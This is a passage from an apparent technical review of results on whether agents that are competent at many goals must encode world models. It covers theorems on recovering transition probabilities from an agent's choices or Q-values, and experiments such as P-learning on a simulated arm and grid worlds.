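This leads to the odd conclusion that an agent to which all states look identical must still know their transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent needs those probabilities to choose the right first action. The theorem does not cover how such an agent could have learned them. The robot with failed sensors could not learn them by looking, so someone who can see the machine would have to tell it which bets it had won. The conclusion can fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

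Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a different kind of model, one that predicts what the agent will observe next. In a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), the agent sees the environment's state only in part, so its predictions depend on its whole history. A long history may never recur, which would make repeated tries impossible. Goyal and Yadav assume that the environment resets from time to time, so that the agent can recreate a history and face the same uncertain event again. The resets can be imperfect, because the agent only has to return to roughly the same beliefs about the state. This adds a small error but exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

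### Certifying one transition at a time

A robot may judge repairs well but not know how often it gets through the corridor. Theorem 1 then guarantees little about either. *World Models in Pieces* instead gives a guarantee for a single transition, using only goals whose highest achievable chance of success depends on that transition. The original proof already estimates each transition from its own bets, so the paper's main new contribution is a test of which estimates are reliable.

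For each r from 0 to n − 1, the algorithm in *World Models in Pieces* lets the agent either start with a and aim for exactly r successes in n tries, or start with b and aim for exactly r + 1. A perfect agent starts with a once r + 1 reaches (n + 1)p. With ten repairs and p = 0.3, it switches from b to a at r = 3, which places p between 3/11 and 4/11. The algorithm takes the middle of that range, 0.318, as its estimate. An imperfect agent's choices give looser limits on p. With δ = 0.1, the same switch places p between 0.252 and 0.388.

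The algorithm then compares the range with the true value of p, which the user has to supply. If p lies inside, the transition passes, and Theorem 3.2 guarantees that the estimate is within

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ)

of the true value, for any δ below ½.

In Theorem 1, n is the goal depth. Theorem 3.2 is stated with n as the maximum goal depth, but in its proof n is the number of tries, and the goals have depth 2n + 1. The paper substitutes the same n into both formulas, so its comparison at n = 100 uses goals of depth 201 for Theorem 3.2 and depth 100 for Theorem 1. With equal depths, the 5.31% that it gives for Theorem 1 would fall to about 4%. Theorem 3.2's limit of 0.67% is still much lower, partly because Theorem 1's formula is loose for nearly perfect agents.

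The pseudocode also differs from the proof in writing each branch as a single order, with all the successes before all the failures. Read literally, this would make the second branch p/(1 − p) times as likely as the first for every r, and a perfect agent would never switch. The proof counts every order with the right number of successes, so the goals are nearly as wide as the original ones. The table compares the three kinds of bet for 50 tries and p = 0.3.

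| Bet at the switch | Sequences joined | Best agent's chance | Range for p, given a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 15 successes, or more than 15 | about 10^15 | 0.57 | 0.291 to 0.311 |
| 15 successes in a row, or 50 failures in a row | 2 | 0.00000002 | 0.292 to 0.302 |
| Exactly 15 successes, or exactly 16 | about 7 × 10^12 | 0.12 | 0.294 to 0.314 |

Bets on an exact count near the switch therefore have a tolerable chance of winning. The certificate also covers bets far from the switch, such as exactly zero or exactly one success, which the best agent wins less than once in two million attempts.

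Certifying an estimate of p requires knowing p. *World Models in Pieces* defends this apparent circularity by saying that the purpose is to audit an agent. A user who has a simulator, logged data or careful measurements of a few critical transitions may want to know whether the agent is reliable there. An online shopping agent, for instance, may depend heavily on a few steps such as logging in and submitting the order form. The paper suggests training agents on bets about these bottlenecks until more transitions pass.

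The certificate does not show that the agent performs reliably, however, because the algorithm checks only its first action. A robot that always chose the better bet and then stopped would pass without ever achieving a goal. Its choices would still reveal an accurate estimate of p, because the estimate depends only on the bets, but a user would need to watch it work before trusting it with a repair. The method also has no difference to detect when an outcome is impossible, since exactly four successes and exactly five then both have a chance of zero. For transitions with probability 0 or 1, the algorithm goes back to the original bets and, if the agent passes, returns the value that the user supplied.

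### When the agent must work out which environment it is in

The environment stays fixed in all these results. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers an agent that faces several environments, called domains. The agent knows its goal but must infer the domain from its own experience, so any knowledge of the domain must be stored in its memory.

Suppose that on some days the new parts fit well and a repair to the open machine works with probability 0.8, while on others they fit badly and it works with probability 0.3. The robot has time for either one repair or one attempt to reach the engineer, which succeeds with probability 0.6. It should attempt the repair on the good days and try to reach the engineer on the bad ones. If the robot stood at the open machine with the same memory on both kinds of day, it would act the same way on both and choose wrongly on one.

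The paper's first theorem makes this quantitative. Let ε be the most by which the agent's expected score falls short of the best possible in any domain, g the gap in value between right and wrong actions at the shared state, and ρ the least chance that a good agent reaches that state. Leaving aside the discount that the theorem applies to later rewards, the distributions of memory contents in the two domains must differ by at least

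1 − 2ε/(ρg)

in total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. In the example g is 0.2. If the robot always reaches the open machine and ε is 0.02, the distance is at least 0.8, and someone who could read its memory could name the kind of day correctly at least 90% of the time.

A difference in memory carries much less information than a transition probability. The robot needs to remember only whether repairing is a better choice than taking the corridor. If the parts gave a repair a 0.7 chance of success on some days and 0.8 on others, repairing would be right on both, and the theorem would not require the robot to distinguish them. Variety in the environment can partly replace variety in the goals, but it reveals only the distinctions that change what the agent should do.

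The paper tests this in ForkWorld, a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, which would be easy in a single fixed environment. But the domain varies between episodes: in some, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, and agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. A memoryless agent that was told the domain always succeeded. A simple classifier reading the agents' internal activity could not identify the domain on their first visit to the fork, because the corridor holds no evidence about it. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% for the one without.

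The second theorem does recover transition probabilities, but it assumes more than competence. It uses goals whose reward depends on the very next state, and it requires that a readout of the agent's memory can predict the best achievable value of each such goal after each possible action. If a goal gives a reward of 1 when the machine is running at the next step and 0 otherwise, the value of repairing is the probability that the repair succeeds. A memory that supports accurate predictions of these values therefore contains the transition probabilities almost by definition. The theorem bounds the error at twice the sum of two inaccuracies, one in the value predictions and one in how finely the goals distinguish next states.

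This is compatible with the proof by Richens and colleagues that the probabilities can't be inferred from an agent's choices on one-step goals. A choice shows only which action the agent ranks first, and a robot can rank repairing above walking without estimating how often either works. Some training methods teach an agent to predict values, and for those methods the assumption is plausible on the goals used in training. But a policy that only outputs actions may meet the standard of competence without making the predictions that the second theorem needs.

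## Sets of goals that leave the environment undetermined

A goal family is too narrow if there are two environments with different transition probabilities and the same policy does equally well in both on every goal. Someone who sees only the policy then can't tell which environment the agent is in. Such pairs exist for some very large families, including one in which a robot has billions of goals.

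### Goals that end at the next step

A next-step goal requires the agent to be in one of a set of acceptable states after its first action. A perfect agent picks the action most likely to land in the set, so its policy is a list of one action for each starting state and each set. To find which environments fit a given list, Richens and colleagues construct environments in which every action in a state has the same effects. Any choice of action is then perfect, so every possible list fits, whatever the transition probabilities are. They conclude in Theorem 2 that the policy puts no limit on any transition probability.

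The robot's table contains a state like this. When the machine is running, it stays running with probability 0.95 whether the robot repairs, walks or alerts. A robot that always chose "alert" in that state would be perfect at every next-step goal, and it would still be perfect if the probability were 0.5 for all three actions.

The construction relies on exact ties, which are rare, but a small change removes them. Suppose that 99 times in 100 the next state comes from a common lottery that ignores the action, and that otherwise it comes from the original table. Each action's chance of landing in a given set is then 1% of its old chance plus a constant that is the same for all actions, so the actions keep their order and the robot's old choices are still the best. If the lottery gets the open machine running with probability 0.1, a repair works with probability 0.107, and if the lottery does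 so with probability 0.9, the repair works with probability 0.899. The robot's choices are the best ones in both cases, so they don't reveal which probability is right.

The choices do reveal which action is more likely to succeed. Given the goal of being either in the office or at a running machine at the next step, the robot repairs, which succeeds with probability 0.8, instead of walking, which succeeds with probability 0.6. An observer who already knew the 0.6, and knew that repairing can't move the robot to the office, could conclude that a repair works at least 60% of the time.

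The original construction also applies to goals that mention only states, however many sub-goals they contain. If all actions have the same effects, the agent has no influence over which states occur, so every policy is equally good at these goals. An observer with no prior knowledge of the environment therefore cannot rule out that all actions have the same effects by watching an agent succeed at them. The probe goals avoid the problem because they also specify actions.

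### Reach goals without a deadline

Even if the observer knows which transitions are possible and wants only their probabilities, reach goals without deadlines don't help. This follows from the first lemma in the proof of Theorem 1, which shows that in a finite, communicating environment some fixed rule reaches any chosen state with probability 1.

The lemma builds the rule backwards from the goal. It first finds the states from which some action has a nonzero chance of reaching the goal in one step, and assigns each state such an action. It then does the same for the states that can lead to those, and continues until every state has an action that may bring the agent one step nearer. An agent that follows the rule may still move away from the goal, but it can try again from whatever state it reaches. Each run of steps has at least a fixed chance c > 0 of reaching the goal, so the chance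 of not having reached it after m runs is at most (1 − c)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

This construction works for any nonzero probabilities. If a repair to the open machine worked with probability 0.0008 instead of 0.8, the robot would need 1,250 attempts on average instead of 1.25, but it would still succeed with certainty by following the same rule. Two environments with the same possible transitions therefore have optimal policies in common for every reach goal. For agents without memory, the full set of optimal policies is the same in both.

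Adding more sub-goals makes no difference if each begins with "eventually". The robot's state–action pairs give about 69 billion sequences of three such sub-goals, and "or" can join any collection of these sequences. The robot can achieve all the resulting goals with certainty, so despite its great depth and width, this set of goals contains no information about the size of any probability. The probe goals contain such information because they use "next", which means that a failed attempt is permanently recorded.

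This result depends on the robot always being able to recover. If a failed repair wrecked the machine for good, the robot would have to weigh the repair against any other way of getting the machine running, and its choice would give information about both.

### Reach goals with a discount

Reinforcement learning usually does penalise delay. With a discount of 0.9, reaching the goal after t steps is worth 0.9^t, so each step of delay costs a tenth of the remaining value. Suppose that action a reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, while action b starts a route that takes three steps and never fails. An agent that keeps trying a obtains a value V that satisfies

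V = 0.9p + 0.9(1 − p)V, so V = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The sure route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. The two options are equal when p is about 0.30, so a perfect agent chooses a if p is above 0.30 and b if it is below. The observer learns only which side of 0.30 p is on, and must know about the sure route to learn that. For example, the agent would act the same way whether p was 0.31 or 0.99.

The dividing line would be at 0.47 if the sure route took two steps and at 0.21 if it took four. In a building with sure routes of two and three steps, an agent's preference for a over the three-step route but not the two-step route would show that p is between 0.30 and 0.47. But these routes are part of the environment, so whoever sets the goals can use only the ones that exist. With a probe goal, the observer can put the dividing line anywhere by choosing a threshold.

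We can infer less about p from an imperfect agent's choice. At this discount, falling 10% short of the best achievable value is the same as arriving one step late. If the agent may fall short by that much, choosing a shows only that p is at least 0.21, and choosing b shows only that p is at most 0.47.

The number of choices a policy makes limits how much all the reach goals together can reveal about the environment. Richens and colleagues ran their experiment in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes. The probabilities of those outcomes add up to 1, so at most four are free for each action in each state, or 400 in total. There are 20 reach goals, one for each state, and for each goal a memoryless policy picks one of the 5 actions in each state, making 400 choices in total. Each choice carries at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits,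 so the whole policy carries at most about 929 bits. With 400 free probabilities, that is at most about 2.32 bits for each, enough to divide the range from 0 to 1 into five parts.

An observer who didn't know which outcomes were possible would be even worse off. There are 15,504 ways to choose 5 outcomes from 20 states, so specifying the possible outcomes for all 100 state-action pairs takes about 1,392 bits, more than the policy can hold. Probe goals don't have this limit, because each extra try adds another goal. With a hundred tries, the switch can fall in any of about a hundred places, which gives up to 6.7 bits about a single transition.

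### Many goals with little variety

Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate Q-values, the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. An observer who can read these values learns much more about the environment than one who sees only which action has the highest value, but correlated goals limit what both can learn.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deterministic maze with one goal. The value of a cell depends only on its distance from the goal, so the Q-values show whether a move brings the agent nearer, but not which cell it leads to when several are equally far from the goal.

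Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general form of this ambiguity. A Bellman update is a one-step look-ahead: it takes the expected reward for the next step and adds the discounted average of some function v over the possible next states. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same updates for all of them. When the rewards are known, this requires the two models to agree on the average

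Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

for each function v and each action that the policies use. Every function thus adds one linear equation for the probabilities of a state–action pair. Adding functions or policies can only shrink the set of models that fit. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones doesn't shrink it at all.

Grimm presents value equivalence as an advantage, because a learner with limited capacity can leave out whatever doesn't affect its values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise criticises classical model learning for putting effort into irrelevant aspects of the environment. But an observer can't recover those aspects from the learner's values.

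Suppose the robot's owners score it on two features of the next state, whether the machine is running and whether the robot is in the office. They set a thousand goals that weight these features differently. For a repair to the open machine, the expected scores show that the machine ends up running with probability 0.8 and that the robot never ends up in the office. These two numbers determine all thousand scores, but they don't determine how the remaining 0.2 is divided between the cover staying off and the cover falling back on. If the owners instead add up the scores over time while the robot follows one fixed routine, they get different equations for the transition probabilities, but still only two. Goals that call for different routines can add more equations.

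Successor features, which Letcher and colleagues mention as one way to train on varied goals, make this structure explicit. The agent learns how much of each feature it can expect to accumulate under a given policy. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the same weighted sum of these totals gives the policy's value for that reward, with no further learning. The weights can be any real numbers, so even two features allow infinitely many goals. This works only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features, which make up the features' linear span. A reward for keeping the cover off is outside the span of the two features above, so the learned totals don't give a policy's value for it.

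Letcher and colleagues show how many goals are enough to determine an environment's transitions when an observer knows the Q-values, the policies and the rewards. In a finite environment without chance, one goal usually suffices, because a typical reward function gives every state a different value and the observer can identify the next state by its value. When outcomes depend on chance, the same average can come from many mixtures of outcomes. A value of 0.5 could mean one certain outcome worth 0.5 or an even chance of outcomes worth 0 and 1. Their theorem for this case requires goals that span the whole state space, so there must be at least as many goals as states. Exact Q-values for the 20 reach goals can therefore be enough to determine every transition probability, even though the choices of action carry at most 929 bits.

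Q-values are never exact in practice, and goals that are nearly alike magnify the errors. For example, one goal might give a score of 1 for a running machine and 0 for the office, while another gives 1 for a running machine and 0.01 for the office. These goals are linearly independent, and their expected scores differ by 0.01 times the chance of ending up in the office. If each expected score is off by 0.005, the estimate of that chance can be off by 1, which is the whole range of a probability.

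Variety can thus be defined exactly. When the observer can read an agent's values, variety is the number of linearly independent equations the goals supply, with nearly identical equations counting for less. When the observer sees only actions, it is the number of different thresholds the goals set within each probability's range. Either number can stay small while the number of goals grows without limit.

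### Goals about what the agent can see

Cifuentes also considers goals that mention only observations and actions, not the true state. If every state looks the same, a goal such as "eventually see a running machine" has no meaning for the agent, and the only goals left are to see the single possible observation and to take actions in some order. The agent can achieve these goals perfectly without knowing anything about the environment.

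Partial blindness can hide which success probability belongs to which step. Suppose that the robot starts in the office and can't see whether the cover is on. The cover is always on when it reaches the machine, so to get the machine running it must succeed once at removing the cover (probability 0.9) and then once at the repair (0.8). Swapping the two probabilities wouldn't change the distribution of the number of attempts it needs. Walking away wouldn't separate the two cases either, because the cover is back on whenever the robot returns. Every goal about what the robot sees and does, including bets on the number of attempts, has the same best chance of success in both environments. Cifuentes leaves open the general question of which transitions an observer can recover from an agent that is optimal on such goals.

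### Unlimited depth and false models

*World Models in Pieces* claims in Proposition 3.1 that for any failure rate δ, there is a goal deep enough that an imperfect agent without memory exceeds δ on it. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which fixes both δ and the depth and requires nothing of the agent on deeper goals. An agent can therefore meet the conditions of Theorem 1 at a depth of 200 and still exceed δ at a depth of 2,000.

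The proof takes a goal on which the agent does worse than the best policy and has the agent repeat it, returning to the start each time. If the agent does 10% worse on each round, it does more than 50% worse after 7 rounds and more than 90% worse after 22. This assumes that the agent acts the same way within the repeated goal as it does when given the single goal, but a goal-conditioned policy can act differently when the goal changes. One could define an agent with memory that does 10% worse than the best policy on one goal and is optimal on all others, and its failure rate would be 0.1 at every depth.

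Theorem 1 provides a better argument for the same practical point. Its error limit shrinks to zero as depth increases, so an agent that stayed within some fixed δ below 1 at every depth would have to know every probability exactly. Suppose a repair works with probability 0.30 and the robot bets as if it were 0.31. Its worst shortfall is about 18% on bets about a hundred tries, 66% with a thousand tries, and 98% with ten thousand. Theorem 1 implies that any agent with a slightly wrong estimate must fail badly on some deep enough bet.

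Theorem 3.3 in *World Models in Pieces* states that a false model of the environment can make a failing agent look competent, and that this model must differ from the true environment by some minimum amount. The proof assumes that such a model exists and establishes only the minimum difference. For some goals, no such model exists. If the goal is "walk now" and a robot starts a repair, it has failed in every possible environment. For goals that mention only states, such a model always exists, because no policy is better than any other in a model where all actions have the same effects.

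The minimum difference also needs a restriction, because it relies on a lemma that if the transition probabilities change slightly, the chance of achieving a goal of depth n changes by at most n times as much. This is true of goals that end within n steps, but not of goals that use "eventually". If repair were the only way to get the machine running, and the chance that each attempt succeeds fell from 0.001 to 0, the chance of eventually getting it running would fall from 1 to 0.

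### How much a single reward reveals

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) object that the goals in Theorem 1 are unnatural and ask what an observer could learn from an agent with a single ordinary reward. The observer starts with a uniform distribution over all environments with n states and m actions, then learns which deterministic, memoryless policy is best for a known reward that depends on the state. They prove that learning this policy gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

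The proof is a symmetry argument. There are mⁿ such policies. If the first of two policies is optimal in some environment, then swapping the effects of the actions they choose in every state where they differ gives an environment in which the second is optimal. Swapping doesn't change volumes in the space of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of it. Environments in which two policies tie for optimal have zero volume. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the original space.

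For the maintenance robot, with four states and three actions, this comes to 6.3 bits about 36 free probabilities. In the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, one policy gives 46.4 bits. Twenty times this is the 929-bit limit for 20 goals, which they would reach only if their optimal policies were statistically independent. The opposite extreme is an environment with two states and two actions, where one goal rewards being in the first state and the other rewards being in the second. The best action for one goal is always the worst for the other, so the second policy adds no information.

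The result doesn't extend to reach goals without a deadline or discount, because these usually have many optimal policies. It also depends on what the observer believes beforehand. Harwood and colleagues extend it to other prior distributions, if relabelling the actions leaves the distribution unchanged. An observer who already knew that only "repair" can mend a machine wouldn't meet this condition, and would learn nothing from seeing the robot choose it.

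### What perfect competence leaves open

An agent that was perfect on every goal in Theorem 1's family could still lack one kind of causal knowledge. Suppose the machine has a warning light. In one step out of ten, the machine overheats and the light comes on, and in the other steps, neither happens. The heat might switch on the light, or a fault in the light's wiring might heat the machine. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases: 0.1 for "hot and lit" and 0.9 for "cool and unlit".

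Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan optimally for any of these goals using only such joint probabilities, almost all of which are compatible with either causal direction. The difficulty arises only for variables that change within the same step. If the robot had an action that disconnected the light, the transition probabilities for that action would show whether the machine still overheated, and an agent competent at bets on that action would have to know them. Without such an action, the causal direction affects no goal in the robot's present environment. It would matter if an electrician disconnected the light, which is the kind of change that the earlier theorem of Richens and Everitt requires an agent to handle.

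## Experiments that recover a world model from an agent

The proofs establish what an observer could infer from an agent that is good at the right goals, but not whether training on ordinary goals produces such an agent, or how much an observer can recover from one that is worse at the right goals. Three papers report experiments on the last two questions, all in small simulated environments. Only Letcher and colleagues trained their agents on goals.

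| Experiment | What the agent learned from | What the observer used | Did the training goals vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, 20 states | Random actions, no goals | First actions on bets between streaks | No |
| *World Models in Pieces*, 20 and 625 states | Random actions, no goals | First actions on bets on an exact count, and the true probabilities | No |
| Letcher and colleagues, robot arm | Four target positions | Q-values for those goals | No |
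| Letcher and colleagues, car in a valley | Four positions, or four velocities | Q-values for those goals | In kind |
| Letcher and colleagues, grid of four rooms | 1 to 68 target cells | Q-values for those goals | In number |

The idea of inferring an agent's model from its behaviour predates Theorem 1. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) describes a method that first trains optimal agents for many settings of a task's parameters, then finds the settings that best explain the observed behaviour. In a simulation where the agent's assumed dynamics were known, the method recovered them. The observer's prior knowledge leaves only a few parameters unknown, so it has little need of varied goals, whereas the algorithms of Richens and colleagues start with no such knowledge.

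### Agents that plan on their own counts

Richens and colleagues used the randomly generated environment from the previous section, which has 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of experience. They then ran Algorithm 2, which offers bets between streaks, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. The table gives some of the mean errors.

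| Maximum goal depth | 500 samples | 2,000 samples | 5,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error up to a depth of about 50, but making them twelve times deeper than that lowers it only from 0.034 to 0.031 for the agents with the most experience. More experience reduces the error much more. At depth 50, going from 500 samples to 10,000 cuts it from 0.157 to 0.034.

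An appendix to the paper explains why. Each agent estimates the transition probabilities from its random experience and stores them as an explicit model. When the observer offers a bet, the agent uses that model to calculate which side is likelier and acts accordingly. Once the bets are fine enough to locate the agent's estimate, the only remaining error is in the estimate itself. Ten thousand random steps give an average of about 100 tries of each action in each state, and 2,000 steps give about 20. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes would give an average error of 0.032 with 100 tries and 0.070 with 20. The corresponding errors in the experiment at depth 600 are 0.031 and 0.072.

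Nobody trained these agents on any goal, although the main text describes agents that learn to generalise to longer goals. The experiment shows that an observer who sees only an agent's actions can recover a world model the agent already has. It can't show that training on goals would produce one, and it doesn't test how varied the goals must be.

It does show that the failure rate can matter very little. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1 guaranteed nothing, yet the recovered models were fairly accurate. The previous section showed that even a slightly wrong estimate leads to such failures on deep enough bets, but the probability that the observer recovers can still be close to the true one. Suppose that an agent takes a probability of 0.20 to be 0.23, and that the observer has it choose between betting on 600 failures in a row and betting on a streak of successes.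 The agent will bet on the successes up to a streak of 106, when it should have stopped at 83. At a streak of 90, it picks the successes even though they are over 50,000 times less likely than the failures, a shortfall of practically 100%. But the observer still recovers 0.23, an error of only 0.03.

This works because the agents' choices always agree with their own estimates. The experiment included no agent that misjudged the odds or planned badly.

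Richens and colleagues also found that the mean error falls roughly as 1/√n, the rate in Theorem 1. Here n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average shortfall stays within 4%, so it measures the agent's skill. The agents became more skilled only because they had more data.

### Certified transitions

*World Models in Pieces* tests its certificate on agents built in much the same way. Ten agents each took 4,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, estimated the transition probabilities, and used those estimates to plan. For any action they had never tried in a state, they assumed all next states were equally likely. The test covered 100 randomly chosen transitions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

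The paper's comparison of 5.31% with 0.67% comes from this test, with n = 100 and δ = 0.01. But in the appendix, 5.31% is the gap between Theorem 1's limit and the observed error, and the matching gap for the new limit is 0.35%. The observed error must therefore be about 0.3%, and Theorem 1's limit about 5.6%. The new limit is still tighter, but the comparison covers only the 7.3% of tested transitions that passed the filter.

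A similar share of transitions would pass by chance. Four thousand random steps give about 40 tries of each action in each state, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 40 tries has a standard error of 0.063. To pass, the estimate must fall within roughly 0.007 of the truth, and about 8% of such estimates would do so by chance. With δ = 0.1, the margin widens to about 0.022, about 27% would pass by chance, and 29.2% did. The certified transitions were therefore probably those for which the random sample happened to be representative, rather than ones the agents had mastered in any special way. The filter compares each agent's choices with the true probability, so it's unsurprising that the estimates it passes are more accurate than the rest.

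One set of results in the appendix is hard to reconcile with the theorem. In an Atari-based environment with 100 states, the mean error at δ = 0.01 rises from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100. At n = 100, the theorem limits the error for a certified transition to 0.008, so the reported mean presumably includes transitions that failed the filter.

The paper's larger example is a maze of 625 cells. An agent first took 30,000 random steps, about ten for each move in each cell. After running the filter, the experimenters placed a key and a door where the agent's route would pass mostly through certified transitions, and a pen and paper in a region with few certified transitions. The agent then planned the shortest route using its estimated model. It reached the key and the door by a nearly optimal path, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept walking into walls and got stuck in loops.

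This illustrates that a map of certified transitions can predict where a planner will succeed, but the evidence is weak because there were only two tasks, and they were placed after the filter had run. The collisions suggest that the agent was wrong about which moves were possible, a more serious error than misjudging a probability. As in the 20-state test, the agent had not practised any goals, so its model's uneven quality came from its random walk, not from a narrow range of training goals.

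### What Q-values add to choices

Many model-free agents store Q-values, and even one of these can reveal a probability that the agent's choices leave open.

Suppose that the maintenance robot's goal is to get the machine running, with a reward of 1 on arrival that shrinks by a tenth for each further step. A repair to the open machine works with probability p and otherwise leaves the machine as it was. The Q-value of repairing, Q, then satisfies

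Q = p + (1 − p) × 0.9Q, so p = 0.1Q / (1 − 0.9Q).

Q is 0.976 if p is 0.8 and 0.811 if p is 0.3. The robot repairs in both cases, so its choice doesn't show which value p has, but an observer who can read Q can calculate p exactly. Q-values also describe the actions the robot rejects, whereas its choice shows only that those actions are no better than the one it took.

This advantage depends on precise Q-values. If the robot's Q-value for a repair were off by 0.01, the estimate of p would be off by about 0.07. The observer must also know the reward and the discount, and the agent must have learned Q-values. Theorem 1 requires only the agent's actions and its competence.

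Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, applied the idea to a single reward in deterministic environments. Subtracting the immediate reward from a Q-value and dividing by the discount gives the value of the next state, so the observer looks for the state with that value. In a small test with exact values, this method identified the next state for every state and action. It made mistakes when the values were less precise, and a smaller loss of precision was enough to cause them when states had similar values. If several states share a value, a second task can help, because the true next state must be a candidate under both tasks. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, had already proved that the optimal values for one goal per state, that of reaching it, determine a deterministic environment completely, apart from labels.

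### How P-learning extracts a model

Letcher and colleagues extended this approach to several goals and to environments with randomness. Their method, P-learning, keeps the trained agent's values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it is consistent with them, whereas Q-learning adjusts the values until they are consistent with the environment.

The procedure starts with a guess at the model and picks a state, an action and a goal. It uses the guess to predict the next state, then adds the reward there to the discounted value the agent assigns to that state. If several next states are possible, it averages over them. If the result differs from the agent's Q-value for the action, the procedure changes the model slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this for other states, actions and goals. If the goals don't determine a unique model, the simplest version of P-learning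 converges to the best-fitting model closest to the initial guess, so part of its output comes from the guess rather than the agent.

One goal typically suffices in an environment without chance, while some environments need a goal for every state. Environments where each action has only a few possible outcomes fall between these. If each action has at most N possible outcomes, N − 1 typical goals are enough for an observer who knows which outcomes are possible, and 2N − 1 are enough for one who doesn't. In the 20-state environment, where each action has at most five outcomes, the first observer can use four goals and the second nine, instead of 20.

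Variety in policies or discounts can't generally replace variety in goals. Letcher and colleagues construct environments with four or more states in which an observer who knows the Q-values of every policy at every discount for one goal still can't determine the transitions.

### An arm with four goals

Their main experiment uses Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, whose state is two angles and two angular velocities. The simulation has no randomness, so a model has to predict the next state rather than a probability. They trained agents to bring the fingertip close to any of four points, which lie one unit from the arm's base in the four compass directions, within the arm's reach of two units. For continuous environments with goals like these, their theorem requires infinitely many goals that cover every dimension of the state, and four positions are far from meeting that requirement.

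The agents learned inaccurate Q-values, with a normalised squared error of 0.57 on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Yet the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This is likely because P-learning needs the values to be consistent from one step to the next but not accurate overall. Q-learning trains for this consistency by comparing the values before and after each real step.

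The low error is less impressive than it looks, because an arm moves very little in one step and even a model that predicted no movement might score well. A second test is more demanding. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, for three goals that the agent had never practised:

- moving the fingertip to a point at the limit of the arm's reach;
- moving the joints to a particular pair of angles;
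- reaching a particular pair of angular velocities.

All three policies were nearly optimal when run in the real simulation. A model without movement could not have produced them, and successor features learned from fingertip positions could not have solved the last two tasks.

Goals about position also reveal something about speed, because an arm that is already swinging towards the target will arrive sooner, so its state has a higher value. The four goals give four values for each action, and the next state has four unknown coordinates, which may be why four goals were enough in practice. Letcher and colleagues suggest more generally that a few goals about some variables lead an agent to encode all the variables that interact with them. The suggestion can't extend to variables that make no difference to any of the goals.

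A separate planner, not the agent, produced the new policies. The agent accepts only fingertip positions as goals, so it could not be given a target speed. Its values contained enough information for that goal, but the agent had no way to use that information.

The agents may also have trained on more than the four listed goals. They used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt again as if a state reached later in the attempt had been the goal. In its standard form, this would have given them practice with many other fingertip positions. Four goals were enough for the extraction, which used only the values for those goals, but the agents may have needed more to learn good values. Training agents without the replay technique would help to show whether they did.

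The same experiment provides the best evidence so far that more competent agents have more accurate models. The researchers trained networks of 42 different sizes, ten times each. The rank correlation between average reward and the error in the extracted model was −0.98, so the more successful networks almost always contained the better models. Average reward was also strongly correlated (0.95) with how well policies trained inside the extracted model did on the unseen goals. However, all 42 networks had the same four goals, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of having more or fewer goals.

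### Changing the goals

Letcher and colleagues used a second environment, MountainCar, to test a change in the kind of goal. It simulates a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley. They trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. By squared error, the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But both models were wrong in nearly the same way, and part of their agreement may come from the extraction method, which used the same settings and a similar starting guess for both.

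Only the FourRooms experiment changes the number of goals. It uses a grid of 68 open cells in four connected rooms, with three versions of the rules. In the windy version, a move goes in the intended direction half the time and otherwise to one side or the other. In the teleporting version, moves are reliable, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room. After extracting a model for each number of goals, the researchers used it to plan routes for two new tasks.

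| Version | Numbers of goals tried | Fewest with near-optimal plans | Enough according to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 1, 3, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Windy | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 (within about 1%) | 4, if the possible outcomes are known |
| Teleporting | 5, 10, 20, 68 | 20 (within about 0.1%) | 68 |

These numbers need some qualification because the single goal in the deterministic version already had a good deal of variety in it. Unlike an ordinary reach goal, it came with a random penalty for each cell, which made 68 different rewards. Even cells at the same distance from the goal therefore had different values.

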